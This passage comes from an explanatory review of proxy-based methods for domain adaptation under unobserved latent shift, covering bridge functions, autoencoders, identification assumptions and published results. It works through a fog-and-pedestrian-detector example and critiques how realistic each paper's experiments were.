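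A suitable proxy can also be hard to find. A thermometer reading carries information about fog, but if people stay indoors when it is cold, the reading also carries information about pedestrians that doesn't come from the fog. The proof fails if such extra links are allowed, or if either the concept or the proxy is dropped. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suspect but have not proved that the proxy must be independent for its error rates to be recovered.

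### What the simulations found

For continuous inputs, the eigendecomposition requires estimating whole probability densities, which becomes impractical with many dimensions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore also trained an autoencoder. Its encoder estimates U from the other four variables, and its decoders reconstruct each variable from only the variables that may influence it under the assumptions.

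They tested this on 10,000 simulated examples with a binary hidden variable, U. U equals 1 in 10% of the source and 90% of the target, and the proxy is very noisy. The scores are AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.956 | 0.686 |
| Covariate shift weights | 0.911 | 0.327 |
| Label shift weights, true proportions | 0.956 | 0.685 |
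| Label shift, estimated by confusion matrix | 0.955 | 0.679 |
| Autoencoder without the assumed structure | 0.955 | 0.673 |
| Autoencoder with the assumed structure | 0.943 | 0.813 |
| Adjustment formula with U known in the source | 0.784 | 0.917 |
| Trained on labelled target data | 0.761 | 0.919 |

The structured autoencoder closes a little over half the gap between ordinary training and the formula with U known. That formula nearly matches training on the target, so most of the remaining loss comes from the difficulty of recovering U. The standard corrections don't help, and covariate shift weighting does worse than guessing.

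The eigendecomposition that the proof depends on did less well. With a proxy this noisy, its continuous version scored lower on the target distribution than ordinary training did, although it helped when the proxy was better. A discrete version, which first sorted the inputs into two clusters, reduced the typical error in the predicted probabilities from 0.194 to 0.056. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues chose the simulation's parameters so that ordinary training would fail and the formula would succeed when U was known. The results therefore show that recovery is possible, but not how often it would be useful.

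### Bridge functions

Recovering U may be unnecessary. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, look for a function h, called a bridge function, that turns proxy readings directly into predictions of the label. In the source it has to satisfy

E_P[Y | c,x] = Σ_w h(w,c) P(w | c,x) for every x

For the blurred shapes, each level of contrast supplies one equation. Among low-contrast patches, 70.9% of readings are damp and 46.4% of patches contain a pedestrian; among high-contrast ones, the figures are 35.6% and 21.1%:

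0.709 h(damp) + 0.291 h(dry) = 0.464

0.356 h(damp) + 0.644 h(dry) = 0.211

The solution is h(damp) = 0.671 and h(dry) = −0.043. These aren't probabilities (one is negative), but their averages are. Now let fog rise from 50% to 90% of these patches. A damp reading then accompanies 87.2% of the low-contrast ones, which the engineer can measure without labels, and

0.872 × 0.671 + 0.128 × (−0.043) = 0.58

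The true share of pedestrians among them is also 58%. At no point did the engineer estimate the share of fog.

The reason is that the source equation averages over the weather. Writing it out gives

Σ_u P(u | c,x) · [ E(Y | c,u) − Σ_w h(w,c) P(w|u) ] = 0 for every x

Tsai and colleagues assume completeness, which means that if a function of U averages to zero at every x and c, it is zero for every value of U that occurs. The bracket must then be zero in each kind of weather. Since nothing inside it depends on how common each kind of weather is, h remains correct in the target. If contrast were equally low in fog and clear air, the two equations would be identical, so completeness would fail and many functions would solve them. But completeness doesn't guarantee that any h exists. If the sensor gave the same readings in all weather, no function of them could reproduce pedestrian rates that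 vary with the weather.

This approach also works when U is continuous, and it does not require knowing how many values U takes. But it requires samples of W and C from the target, whereas the method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues requires only X. Tsai and colleagues estimate h with two kernel regressions, the first predicting the proxy and the second the label.

If there is no concept, several labelled source domains with different distributions of U can replace it. There must be at least as many domains as values of U, and the proxy must take at least as many values as U. If U is continuous, no finite number of domains is enough in general. Tsai and colleagues construct an example in which U is an angle and the error in the bridge function averages to zero in all k source domains but not in the next one. They expect the error to shrink with more domains if the functions involved are smooth.

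In the simulation with concepts, the method's performance stayed close to that of a model trained on the target as the share of U = 1 rose from 10% to 90%. The same was true on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes whose rotation was the hidden variable. With several domains and no concept, the results depended on the distributions of U. In one task, the method's AUROC was 0.885, compared with 0.803 for ordinary training on the pooled sources, 0.804 for domain-adversarial training and 0.943 for training on the target. In another, it was 0.857, compared with 0.848 for ordinary training.

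Tsai and colleagues also ran a small experiment on real chest X-rays, which they resampled to change the link between the patient's sex and the label "no finding". They used the embedding of the radiologist's report as the concept and the patient's age as the proxy. With the concept, adaptation recovered much of the performance of a model trained on the target. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the label comes from the same report, so giving the method the target reports comes close to giving it the target labels. Age is also a doubtful proxy, since an X-ray shows signs of age whatever the value of U. When the method used two source domains instead of the reports, it did no better than kernel methods that used only the source. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the domains may have been too few or too similar for such a small, noisy sample.

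Bridge functions come from research on causal effects, where the question is slightly different. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, want to know what would happen in the target if someone set X to a chosen value. With several domains and discrete variables, h is a function of w and x, and the two questions use it in different averages:

Prediction: Σ_w h(w,x) Q(w|x)

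Intervention: Σ_w h(w,x) Q(w)

If doctors give a new drug mainly to very sick patients, treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even though the drug helps. An insurer forecasting deaths among treated patients needs the prediction, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know the effect of the intervention. A pedestrian detector observes the image without intervening on it, so it needs the prediction.

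### Images as inputs and proxies

An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole input, including parts that have nothing to do with U. Walker, Gretton and Sahani (2023), in *Prediction under Latent Subgroup Shifts with High-Dimensional Observations*, avoid this by using Bayes' rule:

P(x|u) = P(x) P(u|x) / P(u)

A network estimates P(u|x) and the training images stand in for P(x), so no part of the model has to generate an image. The method treats the proxy the same way. After training on the source, it keeps everything fixed except P(u), which it refits to the unlabelled target images. It then predicts by summing over U and C.

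They first added irrelevant dimensions to a simulated input. The autoencoder's accuracy fell to that of ordinary training, while their own model's stayed high. They gave their model two hidden values, the correct number, and gave the autoencoder five because it did worse with two. In a second test, they used photographs from CIFAR-10 as the input and the proxy. Their model adapted when it had enough data, but ordinary training did poorly however much data it had.

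The photographs were real, but Walker and colleagues set the relationships between the variables using their own probability tables. This second test also falls outside the earlier identification theorem. The hidden variable U has three values, but it affects the input only through a choice between two classes of photograph. Many different target distributions of U therefore produce the same distribution of unlabelled images, so the theorem cannot explain the method's success on this test.

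### One proxy and no concept

The method in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) additionally needs only a discrete proxy in the source or several source domains, of which only one must be labelled. It needs no target data until the model is in use, and then only unlabelled inputs.

Their model splits the proxy's distribution into two parts:

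P(w|x) = Σ_u P(w|u) P(u|x)

Other splits fit the proxy data just as well. Suppose the share of damp readings ranges from 20% to 90% across all images. The sensor might read "damp" in 20% of clear weather and 90% of fog, with some images fully revealing the weather. Or the sensor might be perfect, and every image might leave some doubt about the weather.

Prashant and colleagues resolve this by assuming that for each value of U, some input makes that value probable, with P(u|x) at least η, where η > ½. The error in the recovered P(u|x) is then at most of the order of

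(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

which is about 0.01 for η = 0.99, 0.13 for η = 0.9 and 2 for η = 0.6, where the bound says nothing. During training, a penalty favours the least extreme P(w|u), which is the first explanation in the sensor example. Images of thick fog could meet the assumption. The two responses in the fog example could not, because even a weak response makes fog only 6% probable in the source.

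They argue that η approaches 1 as inputs gain more informative dimensions. That helps with recovery, but predictions for inputs that reveal U need no correction, so the method is useful only when some inputs reveal U and many others don't.

After estimating P(u|x), they train a separate final layer, or "expert", for each value of U and average the experts' predictions, weighted by P(u|x). When the model is deployed, they estimate Q(u)/P(u) with the confusion-matrix method and use it to adjust the weights. The table gives accuracy on shifted test data. The last five rows use American census records.

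| Test | Ordinary training | Best other method | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with proxy | 48.4% | 52.3% | 89.6% |
| Simulated, several sources | 46.6% | 49.0% | 81.1% |
| Employment, with proxy | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance, with proxy | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Long commute, with proxy | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income, several sources | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
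| Moved house, several sources | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The gains on real records are much smaller than in the simulations. Several of the competing methods received the true value of U during training, but they use one predictor everywhere, which is the wrong approach if the best prediction depends on U. The bridge method of Tsai and colleagues was also at a disadvantage, because it requires both a proxy and domain labels, and Prashant and colleagues substituted random noise for whichever was missing.

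Only the employment test used real proxies, with public insurance and independent living standing in for the hidden variable, disability. The lead over the best other method was only 0.7 points there, perhaps because insurance in the United States is linked to work in ways unrelated to disability. For the health insurance and commuting tests, Prashant and colleagues generated the proxy artificially. In all three proxy tests they also created the shift, making the minority group 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data.

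### Proxies that can't separate some kinds of weather

A humidity sensor may give the same readings in fog and rain. Completeness then fails, because nothing in the proxy distinguishes the two. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, put all values of U with the same proxy distribution into one latent equivalence class. With fog and rain in a "wet" class and clear air in another, the proxy's distribution in domain z is a mixture over classes:

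P(w|x,z) = Σ_j π_j(x,z) P_j(w)

Here π_j(x,z) is the probability of class j given the input x and the domain z. The condition is that the matrix of these probabilities, with a row for each source domain and a column for each class, has rank equal to the number of classes. For a given input, two domains satisfy it if one is wet 20% of the time and the other 60%. The class probabilities in any target domain are then a linear combination of those in the source domains, so every bridge function that fits the sources gives the same prediction in the target.

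The rank condition can't guarantee that this prediction is correct, because fog and rain may affect the label differently. Suppose a certain patch hides a pedestrian 40% of the time in fog and 10% of the time in rain or clear air, and that fog and rain are equally common in both sources. The pedestrian rates are 13% in the first source and 19% in the second. A target that is wet 60% of the time, like the second source, but always with fog, has the same sensor readings as that source. The method would therefore predict 19%, but the true rate is 28%. Rahiminasab and colleagues add a compatibility assumption to exclude differences within a class that matter for the label. As they state it, however, the assumption concerns the source domains, and the sources in this example satisfy it.

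Their algorithm, PQAL, also chooses which data to collect, since a proxy such as an expert's assessment may be expensive. At each step, it queries the proxy where its estimate of the proxy's distribution is most uncertain. If that uncertainty reliably indicates new information, each query adds an independent direction to the matrix until the available domains can supply no more. PQAL then adjusts the bridge function using a few labelled target examples, although the theorem doesn't require any. In the tests, two of every five queries returned a label as well as a proxy.

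The table gives the mean squared error at the largest of five shifts.

| Data | Ordinary training with a few target labels | Tsai and colleagues' method | PQAL | All target data in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Simulated, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| dSprites images | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Infant health records | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
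| Census records | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Prashant and colleagues' method, which needs a discrete proxy, had an error of 0.473 in the second row. At the smallest shift PQAL had little or no advantage, and another method did slightly better on three of the five datasets. On the simulated data, asking about the most uncertain cases gave lower errors than asking about random ones, and asking about the most typical inputs increased the errors.

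These results support the algorithm more than the theorem. The tests used only two source domains, but the discrete proxy forms four classes and the continuous proxy infinitely many, so the rank condition can't hold. The label also varies within classes. In the first simulation, for example, U = 0.10 and U = 0.35 give the same proxy distribution, but Y is −0.8 X for one and −0.3 X for the other. Target labels probably account for part of PQAL's advantage over Tsai and colleagues' method, but not for its advantage over ordinary training, which also received them.

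### Which assumptions engineers can check

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues accept that their assumptions are typically untestable because U was not recorded, but some of the assumptions have consequences that engineers can check in the recorded data. In the eigendecomposition, the sensor's rates in each kind of weather should be the same for every concept. The pedestrian rates must also lie between 0 and 1. If the input takes more values than the proxy, a bridge function must satisfy more equations than it has unknowns, and a poor fit suggests that something is wrong.

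Rahiminasab and colleagues propose a way to check whether the domains are diverse enough. They estimate the proxy's distribution in each domain, stack the estimates in a matrix and compute its effective rank. A low rank means that the domains are too similar or the proxy is too coarse. They can test compatibility only indirectly. If better proxies or more varied domains raise the rank but don't improve predictions in the target domain, the proxy is probably missing information that matters for the label.

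The latent shift assumption is partly testable. In the fog example, the share of weak responses must lie between 73%, if no images have fog, and 88%, if all of them do. A target with 92% weak responses would refute the assumption. In the town where people walk to work through the morning fog, however, the share is 74.75%, which is within the range. The method would estimate that 12% of the images have fog, when the true figure is 5%. A local weather record would reveal the mistake, but the unlabelled images would not.

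The methods also differ in what they need and in how realistic their tests were:

| Method | Extra source data | Target data | Real parts of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Concept and proxy | Inputs | None |
| Tsai and colleagues, with concept | Concept and proxy | Inputs, concept and proxy | X-rays, reports and ages in one test |
| Tsai and colleagues, several domains | Proxy and domain labels | Inputs and proxy | X-rays and ages in one test |
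| Walker and colleagues | Concept and proxy | Inputs | Photographs in one test |
| Prashant and colleagues | Proxy or several domains | Inputs | Census inputs and labels, one set of proxies |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues | Proxy and domain labels | Inputs, proxy and a few labels | Inputs and domains in two tests |

Simulation is hard to avoid because researchers need to know a hidden variable's true value to measure whether a method has recovered it. But in every test with real labels, the researchers chose the hidden variable and created the shift by resampling or regrouping the data. None of these experiments used driving images, where fog, rain, darkness and traffic may all change together and no single recorded proxy is likely to track them all.

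A car maker could still test the final probabilities by labeling a small sample from the target. Among 200 weak responses from the foggy target, there should be about 4 pedestrians if the uncorrected estimate of 2.1% is right and about 16 if the corrected estimate of 8.1% is right, a difference that chance would rarely produce.
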